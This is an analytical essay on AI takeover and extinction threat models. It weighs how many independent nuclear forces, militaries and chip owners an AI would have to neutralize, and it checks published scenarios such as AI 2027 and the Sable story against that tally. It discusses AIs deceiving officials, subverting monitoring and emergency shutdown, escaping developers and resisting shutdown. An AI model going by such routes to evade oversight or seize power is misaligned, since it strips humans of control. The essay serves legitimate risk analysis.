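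The conquests are clearer evidence that capturing one center of power can help capture the next. According to *Conquests*, the Spanish established colonies among the Maya only with the help of former Aztec warriors and other Mesoamerican allies. The centralized Aztec empire fell first, and its former warriors then fought against its divided neighbors.

The Itza, a Maya people, kept their independence for more than 170 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, but they never came close to driving Spain out of Mexico. In terms of the k-out-of-n calculation, some centers survived, but not enough to reverse the outcome. The Maya are therefore evidence only that division can delay a conqueror.

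How long redundancy delays an attacker depends on whether it can fight every center at once. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance per decade of neutralizing each center still standing. If it works on all of them at the same time, it needs 10 years for an even chance of defeating one center, about 38 years for all nine and about 59 years for all 40. If it can deal with only one at a time, 40 centers will take it forty times as long as one, on average. Spain was short of soldiers and often distracted by richer targets, so it was closer to the second case. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might be closer to the first, in which case redundancy would give its opponents much less extra time.

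### Which numbers matter and which can be estimated

How much each number matters depends on how many centers there are. The table starts with p = 0.9, c = 0.1 and one survivor being enough, then changes one of these at a time. The percentages are the AI's chance of success.

| Change | With 4 centers | With 40 centers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 69% | 11% |
| Twice as many centers | 49% | 10% |
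| p rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | 83% | 22% |
| Humanity needs two survivors | 95% | 17% |
| c rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 72% | 21% |

With only four centers, k matters most, and an extra center is valuable. With 40, p and c matter most, and an extra center adds almost nothing. The most defensible count of nuclear-armed resisting centers is four, so the left-hand column is closer to the real situation unless many conventional armies could also threaten the AI.

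Of the four numbers, n is the easiest to estimate, because public sources usually show who commands a force and who supplies it, although the answer depends on how long the contest lasts. Estimating k takes judgment, but facts can inform it, such as whether one country's weapons could reach what the AI relies on.

Even for machines, c is hard to estimate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe how American researchers estimate it for nuclear power plants from decades of records. They found 164 common-cause failures between 1997 and 2001 but only 13 between 2017 and 2020, and they warn that estimates will become more difficult as the data run out. About 1 percent of the cases in which a motor-driven pump failed to start involved two pumps at once, but this rose to 3.5 percent when the cause was environmental.

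Governments have no comparable records of AI attacks, but they can still look for the dependencies that make c high, for example by switching off a shared service during an exercise and seeing which forces stop working. Such exercises would reveal accidental dependencies more reliably than they would reveal weaknesses only a clever attacker would find.

There is no good way to estimate p, because no AI has tried to neutralize a state and the answer depends on how capable the AI is. This is the most serious limit on the calculation. If there are 40 independent centers and one survivor is enough to stop the AI, its chance of success is 1.5 percent when p is 0.9 and 67 percent when p is 0.99, and no available evidence could distinguish those two values. Anyone who cites the world's 193 countries as proof of safety is therefore making an unstated assumption about p, and also assuming that c is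 close to zero.

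## The reach needed to kill nearly everyone

An AI would have far more targets if it had to kill people instead of neutralizing governments. More than eight billion people live in almost every climate on Earth, and an AI that wanted humanity extinct could not leave even a few thousand of them alive. In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organization, published a study of whether an AI could cause human extinction.

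### RAND's three cases

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarized it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025). The team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted any catastrophe with survivors as falling short of extinction.

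The first case was nuclear war. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the team expected the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to leave survivors who could restore the species. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes the study's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction."

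Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for an AI would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening, because it would have to reach them some other way. The team could not establish that a pathogen would be likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

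In the third case, climate change, the team judged that people could survive warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving toward the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent, and enough of them could in principle leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

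The hypothesis therefore held up in one case, was undecided in another and may have failed in the third. Dispersal protects people only when some places are safer than others, and people cannot move away from a threat that affects the whole atmosphere.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that raises awareness of such risks, objected that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair criticism of any reassurance based on the list. The study also acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. But isolated communities would be an obstacle to any method, since humanity would not be extinct if some of them survived.

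### Four capabilities

According to Scientific American, the RAND team found that an AI would need four things to kill everyone. It would have to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help it and hide its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without people to maintain it, because completing an extinction would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

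An AI that only wanted power could succeed with less reach than one that set out to kill nearly everyone. It would still need to persuade people, conceal its plans and have some control over the physical world, though officials who obeyed it could provide that control. It would not need to want anyone dead. It would not need to be able to run without people either, because engineers and power-station workers would still be alive to keep it running, and they might not know whom they were working for.

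The need to operate without people is probably the biggest difference today. AI runs on chips and electricity that depend on thousands of companies and their staff. According to the study, after enough deaths in the pathogen case, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep its workforce alive. This protection will weaken if robots learn to do the maintenance, but people will stay about as geographically spread out as they are now.

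### How many survivors are enough

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated the chance that humanity would die out within about a generation after catastrophes of different sizes, assuming no second catastrophe followed. The table combines these estimates with a rough judgment of how each level of loss would affect organized resistance.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Organized resistance | Rodriguez on extinction |
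|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 4 billion | Many states might still function | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | About 800 million | Some states might still function | Very unlikely |
| 99% | More than 80 million | Probably over, apart from isolated forces | Not estimated |
| 99.99% | More than 800,000 | Over | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | About 80,000 to 8,000 | Over | Becomes more likely than not in this range |

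The rows also differ in the amount of other damage. In Rodriguez's 50 percent case, roads, power lines and the climate stay intact, while the 90 percent and 99.99 percent cases include wrecked infrastructure and several years of severe cooling.

Killing 99 percent of people would leave about as many as now live in Germany, scattered across the world. A country of 10 million would have 100,000 people left, too few to run its army, its power grid and its hospitals. The AI might then face no organized opponents, but it would still be far from causing extinction.

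Even so, killing 99 percent of people might not end resistance at once. A British nuclear-armed submarine on patrol could survive with its whole crew, its missiles and the prime minister's letter, and follow the letter's instructions until the food ran out. An AI could also neutralize that submarine without killing anyone, by deceiving the prime minister before the letter was written. The share of people killed is a poor measure of how much power humanity has left, as Sienicki and Sienicki also argue.

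Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could restore the species at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, and Vermeer puts it at a few thousand. Falling below the minimum would not make extinction certain. Rodriguez gives the example of the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people alive 600 to 800 years ago. The group has higher rates of several inherited diseases but still grew rapidly.

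Survivors would also need to know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez cites the Franklin Expedition, more than 100 well-equipped explorers who were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died in a region where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. Most city dwellers might do no better at first. But probably one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and leftover food could keep others alive for a year or more while they learned.

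### Why the last few thousand are the hardest

Small groups scattered across the world are hard to eliminate for the same reason that independent armies are hard to defeat. Rodriguez imagines eight million survivors living in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group independently had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 would die out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same pessimistic odds, the chance that all would die out would be 45 percent, though a group that large is less likely to disappear.

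Rodriguez's figures are better evidence about the aftermath of a catastrophe than about a deliberate campaign, because they assume that each group's survival is independent of the others'. That assumption is reasonable for droughts, storms and crop failures, which rarely strike everywhere at once, but poor for an AI that is looking for survivors, since every group then faces the same opponent.

An AI could be very likely to win power but quite unlikely to exterminate humanity. Suppose that 200 isolated communities are each large enough to restore the species, and that an AI has a 99 percent chance of eliminating any one of them. Its chance of eliminating all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. With the same odds against each of the four independent nuclear forces, its chance of neutralizing all four would be about 96 percent.

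If the AI could try again with the same odds against each community that survived the first attempt, the chance that all 200 would be gone would rise from 13 percent to 98 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why RAND's requirement that an AI keep operating without people is so important. An AI would get only one attempt if its power stations failed along with the rest of society, but it could continue for centuries if it had its own industry.

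### The Rotterdam argument

In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that the study measured the wrong thing, because people who seize power by force seldom kill everyone they want to rule. Germany invaded the Netherlands on May 10, 1940, and bombed Rotterdam on May 14, and the Dutch commander signed the surrender the next day. The Observatory counts 1,150 deaths in a population of 9 million and concludes that killing about 0.01 percent of the Dutch was enough to gain control of the rest. It argues that an AI could take control in a similar way and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

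The percentage is about right. Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam. The Netherlands surrenders* puts the bombing's death toll at around 850. A 2022 official list has 711 deaths for May 14 and at least 1,150 for the whole period from May 10. Each of these figures is roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. If every country surrendered after losing the same share of its people, an AI could take control of humanity by killing about a million people, or one in 8,000.

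But the bombing was only the last step in the defeat of the Netherlands, and the 0.01 percent measures only that step. German tanks had already entered the core of the country, and the Dutch air force had practically ceased to exist. Germany also threatened further attacks, and Joods Monument's *Bombardment of Rotterdam* names Utrecht, The Hague, Haarlem and Amsterdam as the next targets. The Dutch commanders surrendered because they were losing the war and could not protect these cities.

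Other countries have withstood much worse bombing. The air raids on Britain in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians, almost seven times the Dutch toll as a share of the population, and Britain did not surrender. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) analyzed more than thirty air campaigns and found that success came from attacking an enemy's military strategy rather than its economy, people or leaders. In a later article, he describes the bombing of civilians to force a surrender as "rarely, if ever, effective."

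Pape's findings imply that Rotterdam is a bad model for how states usually behave, but they are compatible with the Observatory's broader claim. An AI would need to do more than frighten people to take control. Taking control would still be less deadly than exterminating a population, because defeating an army's plans usually takes far fewer deaths.

### What survived the Dutch surrender

A second problem with the example is that the Netherlands was one country in a large war, and Germany captured it without capturing everyone who could make decisions for it. Queen Wilhelmina reached London on May 13, and her ministers continued as a government in exile. The province of Zeeland stayed out of the surrender on their authority, according to Joods Monument, and held out for several days with French help. The exiled government still controlled the oil of the Dutch East Indies, Caribbean refineries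 and a large merchant fleet.

It came close to doing so. The prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, wanted to return home and collaborate with the Germans, but the queen dismissed him. The surviving Dutch center of power therefore depended on very few people, and an attacker that could persuade or deceive them might have neutralized it without further bombing.

The exiles could not have freed the Netherlands alone. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Liberation of Holland* lists Canada, Britain, the United States and Poland among the countries whose forces drove the Germans out. Poland was itself occupied when its soldiers joined the campaign. From September 1944 to May 1945, the First Canadian Army advanced "town by town, canal by canal" (Veterans Affairs Canada, 2025). More than 7,600 Canadians died in the fighting.

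Rotterdam therefore shows how one center can fall with few deaths, but not how all of them could. Germany eventually lost because centers beyond its reach remained able to fight. For the analogy to work, an AI would also have to capture the equivalents of London, Washington and Ottawa, or make them unwilling to help.

The occupation does support the Observatory's other point, that control makes later killing easier. Between 1940 and 1945 the Germans murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, almost ninety times the number of people who died in Rotterdam. They could do this only after the country surrendered, and the liberation ended it. An AI that nobody could remove from power would not have its time limited in this way.

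### Two tasks side by side

Taking power and killing everyone differ in almost every respect that matters to a count.

| | Taking power | Killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| What to count | Groups and institutions that can decide and act | People |
| What the AI must reach | Every resisting center, and later any rebuilding center that becomes a threat | Every group that could survive and have children |
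| What it can leave | Billions of people, most towns and most industry | Nobody, or too few people to last |
| Follow-up | Keep people from regaining power, for as long as it rules | Find the isolated survivors, with nobody left to maintain its machines |
| Effect of dispersal | Small, unless the ability to act is dispersed too | Large if the harm must reach each place separately, small if it reaches everywhere |

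The invented world of five countries illustrates the last row. Suppose the people of Estry, which has no armed forces, move from ten towns into a thousand villages. An AI seeking power would still have to overcome Arden and Bresk, the two resisting centers, so the move makes its task no harder. But to kill everyone, it would have to reach a thousand places in Estry instead of ten.

Suppose instead that Arden splits into three states, each with its own leadership and arsenal. The number of resisting centers rises from two to four. A contagious disease would spread much as before, because it passes between people who meet, whoever governs them. A gas in the atmosphere would too, because it can also cross a state's territory without defeating its government.

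The number of governments still somewhat affects harms that spread by themselves. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a few island governments kept the virus out for two years or more by closing their borders. Independent governments also make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, since any one of them could notice it and warn the others. If ten governments each had an independent 20 percent chance of noticing, the chance that none would notice would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single government. Vermeer's recommendations include better pandemic surveillance and restrictions on the most potent warming chemicals, both of which would work mainly at this early stage.

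### Who would die after a takeover

RAND considered an AI that attacks humanity while people still run the world, but the risk is different once an AI has taken over. In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs did take over, about half of the people then alive would die, and there would be about a 25 percent chance that the takeover would cause human extinction within 300 years. The estimate of half is an average over outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to everyone dying. Greenblatt calls the notes "low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

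The 25 percent has three parts:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes Earth uninhabitable for people | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The AIs actively want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing helps the AIs win or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial growth has not already caused extinction. In the 75 percent of cases where humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die. That adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25 percent from extinction, giving the overall estimate of about half.

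The largest cause of extinction in this breakdown does not require an AI to have extinction as its goal, which RAND considers essential. An AI that kept expanding its factories and power supply could eventually destroy the environment people need. It would not have to search for isolated communities, since the damage would reach them too. RAND's requirement makes sense for an AI that still has to overcome opposition and hide its plans, but it is much less convincing for one that already holds all the power.

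Greenblatt is more hopeful than this might suggest, because sparing people would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources such an AI could eventually obtain. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a preference at about 85 percent, and the chance that it would fail to protect people even if it existed at about 20 percent, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that it exists and works.

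One reader who accepted the structure of this argument estimated at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little about humans. At that estimate, extinction would be more likely than survival unless the AI had no interest in rapid industrial growth. No evidence can settle the disagreement yet, because it is about the motives of systems that do not exist. In either view, humanity's survival after a takeover depends mostly on what the AI wants, and very little on how widely people are scattered.

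### Weaker AIs and deadlier attempts

The number of resisting centers matters most for the deaths in the last row of Greenblatt's breakdown, because a weaker AI has more reason to kill in order to win. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Many rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

But a weaker AI would also be less able to kill everyone, because it would be more likely to depend on human workers and less likely to find every isolated community. Greenblatt's figures fit this pattern. In them, industrial growth and fighting for power kill similar shares of people on average, 30 and 25 percent, but industrial growth is three times as likely to cause extinction. A struggle with an AI only just strong enough to win may be most likely to kill an enormous number of people but leave many survivors.

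### When each task is the harder one

For an AI that has not yet taken over, killing everyone is usually harder than taking over. Unless it can act in secret, it must deal with the same governments and armies that stand in the way of a takeover. It must then also reach people who pose no threat to it, after losing the workers who kept its machines running. The difference in difficulty is greatest if it has to attack each place separately and smallest if it has a method that reaches everywhere.

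Causing human extinction could be easier than taking power for an AI that had a method of doing so and did not care about its own survival. It would need to escape notice only until the harm was irreversible, and could then let itself be destroyed. An AI that wanted to rule would have to defeat or win over every center able to dislodge it, keep enough industry intact to maintain itself, and prevent a recovery for generations, whereas extinction requires no further effort once it is complete. RAND's greenhouse-gas case comes closest to such a method, although the study does not show that an AI could carry it out.

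After a secure takeover, killing everyone would be far easier. Nobody could interrupt it, and an AI that could maintain its own machines could take as long as it needed. Humanity's dispersal can therefore be a good reason to doubt that an AI could exterminate us in a sudden attack, but it offers much less protection from an AI that has already taken control.

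## Checking published takeover scenarios against the tally

Several writers have described in detail how an AI might take over the world, some as a forecast and others only to illustrate an argument. Either way, the AI has to deal with the governments, armies, companies and remote places that could stop it or outlast it, so a reader can use the tally of those centers as a checklist for each scenario.

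### How to check a claim

Checking a scenario starts with its outcome, which may be disempowerment, extermination or both, and its timeline, which determines which version of the tally applies. If the contest lasts many months, the AI faces four independent nuclear forces and about ten other militaries. If it lasts a few weeks, Britain counts as a fifth nuclear force, there may be 32 other militaries, and seven large owners of AI chips count separately. If the AI's rule is supposed to be permanent, the tally also includes the countries that could rebuild.

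Then ask these questions about each kind of center:

1. Does the AI destroy, disable, capture, deter or deceive it, or does the AI ignore it?
2. Does the explanation cover every member of the group or only the strongest?
3. If one event neutralizes several centers, do they all depend on the same thing, and does any of them have a fallback?
4. If the AI ignores a center, why can't that center act before the AI's position is secure?
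5. What do the remaining centers do when they notice that others have fallen?

Any question a scenario leaves unanswered counts as a gap, where the reader has to supply an assumption. A gap does not refute the scenario, because the writer may have left something out to save space.

People who say an AI could not take over should answer the same questions. A skeptic who points to France's submarines has to explain how France would know an emergency had begun, and what its missiles would hit.

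### Four routes to power

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-5, an AI that becomes a trusted adviser to most senior US officials and secretly reaches an agreement with China's leading AI. Each AI then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over weapons and new robot factories to AI. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, which is supposedly designed to serve all of humanity but actually serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when the successor already controls most governments and industry, it kills nearly everyone.

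SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a study guide to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In the book's story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer and secretly causes a pandemic. People need Sable's help to design a cure for each patient, so they devote the world's AI chips to running it and let robots replace workers who have died. A tenth of humanity dies in the first six months. About three years after its creation, Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone.

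Alexey Turchin makes more modest assumptions in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He supposes neither superintelligence nor self-copying microscopic machines are possible. His AI takes over one country with help from people there and rules it through human puppets. It spends about a year building a robot workforce, then attacks the rest of the world.

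The fourth scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), comes from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and changes two assumptions of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two close American competitors, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 escapes, allies itself with China's leading AI and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. But the United States has another AI on its side. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent, so they settle for a deal that gives them three quarters of the resources of space and leaves people Earth and the remaining quarter.

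### The nuclear-armed states that come second

*AI 2027* explains at length how AIs capture the American and Chinese governments. But its race ending names no other nuclear-armed state after Agent-5 wins OpenBrain's trust. In that ending, the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror" and eventually dies.

In *AI 2027*, the two captured countries have about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, close to Epoch AI's real-world estimates. But by SIPRI's figures they have only 44 percent of the world's stockpiled nuclear warheads, and Russia alone has 45 percent. An AI that captures the two leaders in AI has therefore not captured the two largest arsenals. The story also leaves two of the four independent nuclear forces, Russia's and France's, unexplained for more than two years.

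*AI 2027* does treat nuclear weapons as important early in the story. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup. Nobody has threatened it, but it decides the risk is too high because people might still manage to switch it off. A footnote adds that people still have advantages such as access to nuclear weapons, and might stop the AI permanently or delay it for a long time.

Later, both superpowers have new missile interceptors, and a list of possible weapons includes one for neutralizing nuclear submarines. Such weapons might also work against Russia and France, but nobody in the story uses them that way. It is also unclear why Russia would wait while two rivals built weapons that could disarm it. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect Russia to start sabotaging its rivals' AI projects. The later scenario is more convincing on this point, because Russia and China warn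 that further American AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

Turchin deals with foreign arsenals in a single line about a surprise attack on anything that could retaliate, without explaining how the AI would find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher. He argues that an AI that could take over one country might not be able to take over all of them in the same way. In his view, a secret adviser might be enough in North Korea, whereas the United States would require a puppet who could win elections, and coordinating such different plots would be hard. If he is right, differences between political systems help keep centers independent, even when the countries buy the same technology.

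In SuperSummary's account of the Sable story, Sable does not treat nuclear-armed states separately. Every country needs the same cures, and this dependence is meant to neutralize them all. It would not neutralize a government that could find cures with its own AI. A few military AI labs in the story might make this possible, because their networks are not connected to the internet and Sable cannot reach them. Sable starts the pandemic partly because it fears competing AIs. Every AI chip in the world later runs Sable's model, but SuperSummary does not explain why those labs gave up theirs.

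### Armies, computers and remote places

The armies these scenarios omit matter less than the nuclear forces they omit, since few of those armies could reach an AI on another continent. *AI 2027* also partly explains how other governments come to cooperate. By late 2029, investors in the first robot factories have become so rich that other countries readily accept factories of their own.

The AI Futures Project gives other governments a much larger role. Agent-4 contacts leaders in several dozen countries, and the United States responds by offering 15 percent of its AI computing power to governments that let it inspect their data centers. Its closest allies and a number of other countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4. Of the four scenarios, this one has the most complete treatment of other states and is the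 only one in which the takeover fails.

*AI 2027* is strongest on the owners of AI chips. American officials have an emergency plan to take data centers from OpenBrain's competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The officials would then have merged several centers of power into one before the AI had to neutralize any of them. In the later scenario, the president uses the same legal powers to move most of OpenBrain's chips to the company with the trustworthy AI. Concentrating the chips helps humanity in this case only because the government has chosen the right company.

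Officials in *AI 2027* also worry that an AI might escape and find protection in a hostile country, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. The system does not save them in the race ending because Agent-5 has subverted the monitoring that might have alerted them to use it. This is neutralization by deception, since the shutdown system and the people in charge of it are still in place.

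All three scenarios that end in extermination account for remote communities. In *AI 2027* and Turchin's essay, machines hunt down the survivors. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, industrial growth can boil the oceans and make the planet uninhabitable. These outcomes do not help explain how the AI reaches the point where it can cause them.

### The scenarios side by side

The table shows what happens to each kind of center. "Gap" marks something that the reader has to fill in.

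| Kind of center | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable | Turchin | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | AIs capture the US and China | All need Sable's cures | AI captures one country | AIs control much of China's military but fail to capture the US |
| Other nuclear-armed states | Gap until the mass killing | Gap if any can manage without Sable | Surprise attack, with a gap for hidden forces | Russia, India and Pakistan host the AI, and US allies oppose it |
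| Other militaries | Gap, but most could not reach the AI | Gap if any can manage without Sable | Gap, since the attack gets little detail | Many governments choose a side |
| Owners of AI chips | AIs capture them through companies and governments | They run Sable on all their chips, with a gap for isolated military labs | AI builds its own chips, with a gap for owners abroad | US keeps its chips and its own AI |
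| Places that could rebuild | Machines hunt survivors | Earth becomes uninhabitable | Machines hunt survivors | People keep Earth |

The AI doesn't defeat the centers one at a time in any of these stories. It captures one or two leading states, or it makes everyone depend on it at once. Two of the gaps close only when the AI starts killing people on a huge scale. In Turchin's essay, the AI conquers other countries through this killing, so it has to succeed against governments that are still free to fight. In *AI 2027*, the AI has already won before the killing starts, and the gap is in the years before.

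### Why one or two captures might be enough

An AI that controls the strongest state has that state's army, money and computers, and it may grow faster than all its opponents. In *AI 2027*, the new factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the robot economy would double in about a year even without trade. As the AI grows, the other states become relatively weaker, until all of them together could no longer dislodge it, however many remain.

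The argument does not require superintelligence. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AI with ordinary human abilities could do more work than the experts of every government, if the copies cooperated. Dividing humanity into more states would not increase the number of people opposing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the argument furthest. A review in Lawfare quotes them comparing humanity's position to that of "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern military. They also compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. People can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Abram Demski argued similarly, in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan its critics could examine. If so, we learn little about the real danger by finding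 a flaw in a published plan.

Another commenter there, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that disputes about an AI's exact methods are really disputes about how much smarter than people it would be. That is probably true of many such disputes. Someone who imagines an AI outmatching the Russian general staff as thoroughly as Stockfish outmatches a beginner will not care that *AI 2027* leaves out Russia.

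### The period before the AI is secure

The best reply is that all four AIs are at first too weak, and each adjusts its plan to an obstacle it cannot overcome. Agent-5 postpones its coup. Turchin's AI hides behind human puppets because the country it controls is most exposed to foreign attack while the robots are being built. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that Sable does not kill everyone at first because its data centers would fail without people to maintain them. The AIs in the fourth scenario give up on conquest and negotiate.

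The number of independent centers matters most during this period, which could be long. Suppose an AI's robot economy starts at 5 percent of the size of everyone else's and doubles every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year. The AI would need about four and a half years to catch up. If its economy doubled every six months, it would need a little over two years. It might achieve military superiority well before then, but other governments would still have many months to notice the growth and respond. Turchin thinks the robot industry would have to become comparable in size to the whole world economy, and he admits that hiding it could be difficult.

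The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a much weaker player. An AI in a rented data center starts with far fewer resources than the governments it would have to defeat, and the tally roughly measures that disadvantage. The cavalry regiment comparison also leaves out this disadvantage, because it gives the AI modern weapons before the battle starts.

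The two scenarios from Kokotajlo's group suggest that which centers an AI captures matters more than how many. In *AI 2027*, AIs capture two of the four independent nuclear forces, the American and the Chinese, and win. In the later scenario, they also have partial control or strong influence in two, China and Russia, but would probably lose a war. The difference is the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips and, in the later scenario, an AI willing to defend it.

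These outcomes are invented, so they show only what the writers consider plausible. The writers also disagree. The later scenario's main author, identified as Steven, is more optimistic than the rest of the team about making AI safe. Kokotajlo found the story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he takes it seriously because similar upheavals often occur in the simulation exercises his group runs. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

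### How much a gap should count

In his reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo wrote that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than *AI 2027*, which he and his coauthors had been under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive attack. He still thought humanity's prospects would be grim if the first superintelligence was misaligned but trusted by its developer and the US government, because it would be both more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

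That claim is more careful than the chess comparison because it separates the AI's skill from the resources it has captured. It also makes the count more relevant, because in a messy war the AI might have to fight Russia and France instead of surprising them.

Kokotajlo has also admitted that *AI 2027* has a gap that favors humanity. In its other ending, people decide to shut down Agent-4, and it "just rolls over and dies". He now thinks it would probably find some way to resist. He had earlier challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario, running to about 2035, in which misaligned AIs win the trust of companies and politicians but fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who built the necessary defenses in time. The challenge is fair, and a skeptic who cannot write such a scenario also has a gap in their argument.

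Yudkowsky and Soares defend their story differently. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and could plausibly have let Sable jump straight to superintelligence. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the technology in the final chapter their best guess at what is physically possible. According to SuperSummary, they predict only the outcome. They can therefore dismiss the isolated military labs as a detail, but then the story adds little evidence for the outcome, and their case depends on the general argument that a superintelligence would win from almost any starting position.

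Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, objects to Sable for the opposite reason. He thinks the story already has too many twists, and that each one gives readers another chance to find it crazy. He singles out the new technique that suddenly makes Sable much smarter as an unjustified assumption that favors the authors' position. His objection also applies to filling gaps, because a scenario with a separate plot for each of the nine nuclear-armed states would be less likely to come true exactly as written.

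A reader therefore need only ask whether the method that worked on the first state could work on the others, and whether they would have time to react, rather than demand nine separate plots. For *AI 2027*, the simplest fix would be for Russia and France to adopt the same AI advisers as the United States, which would require no new weapons and no search for submarines. The story would then need to explain why two governments that value their independence so highly would trust an American or Chinese AI during an arms race.
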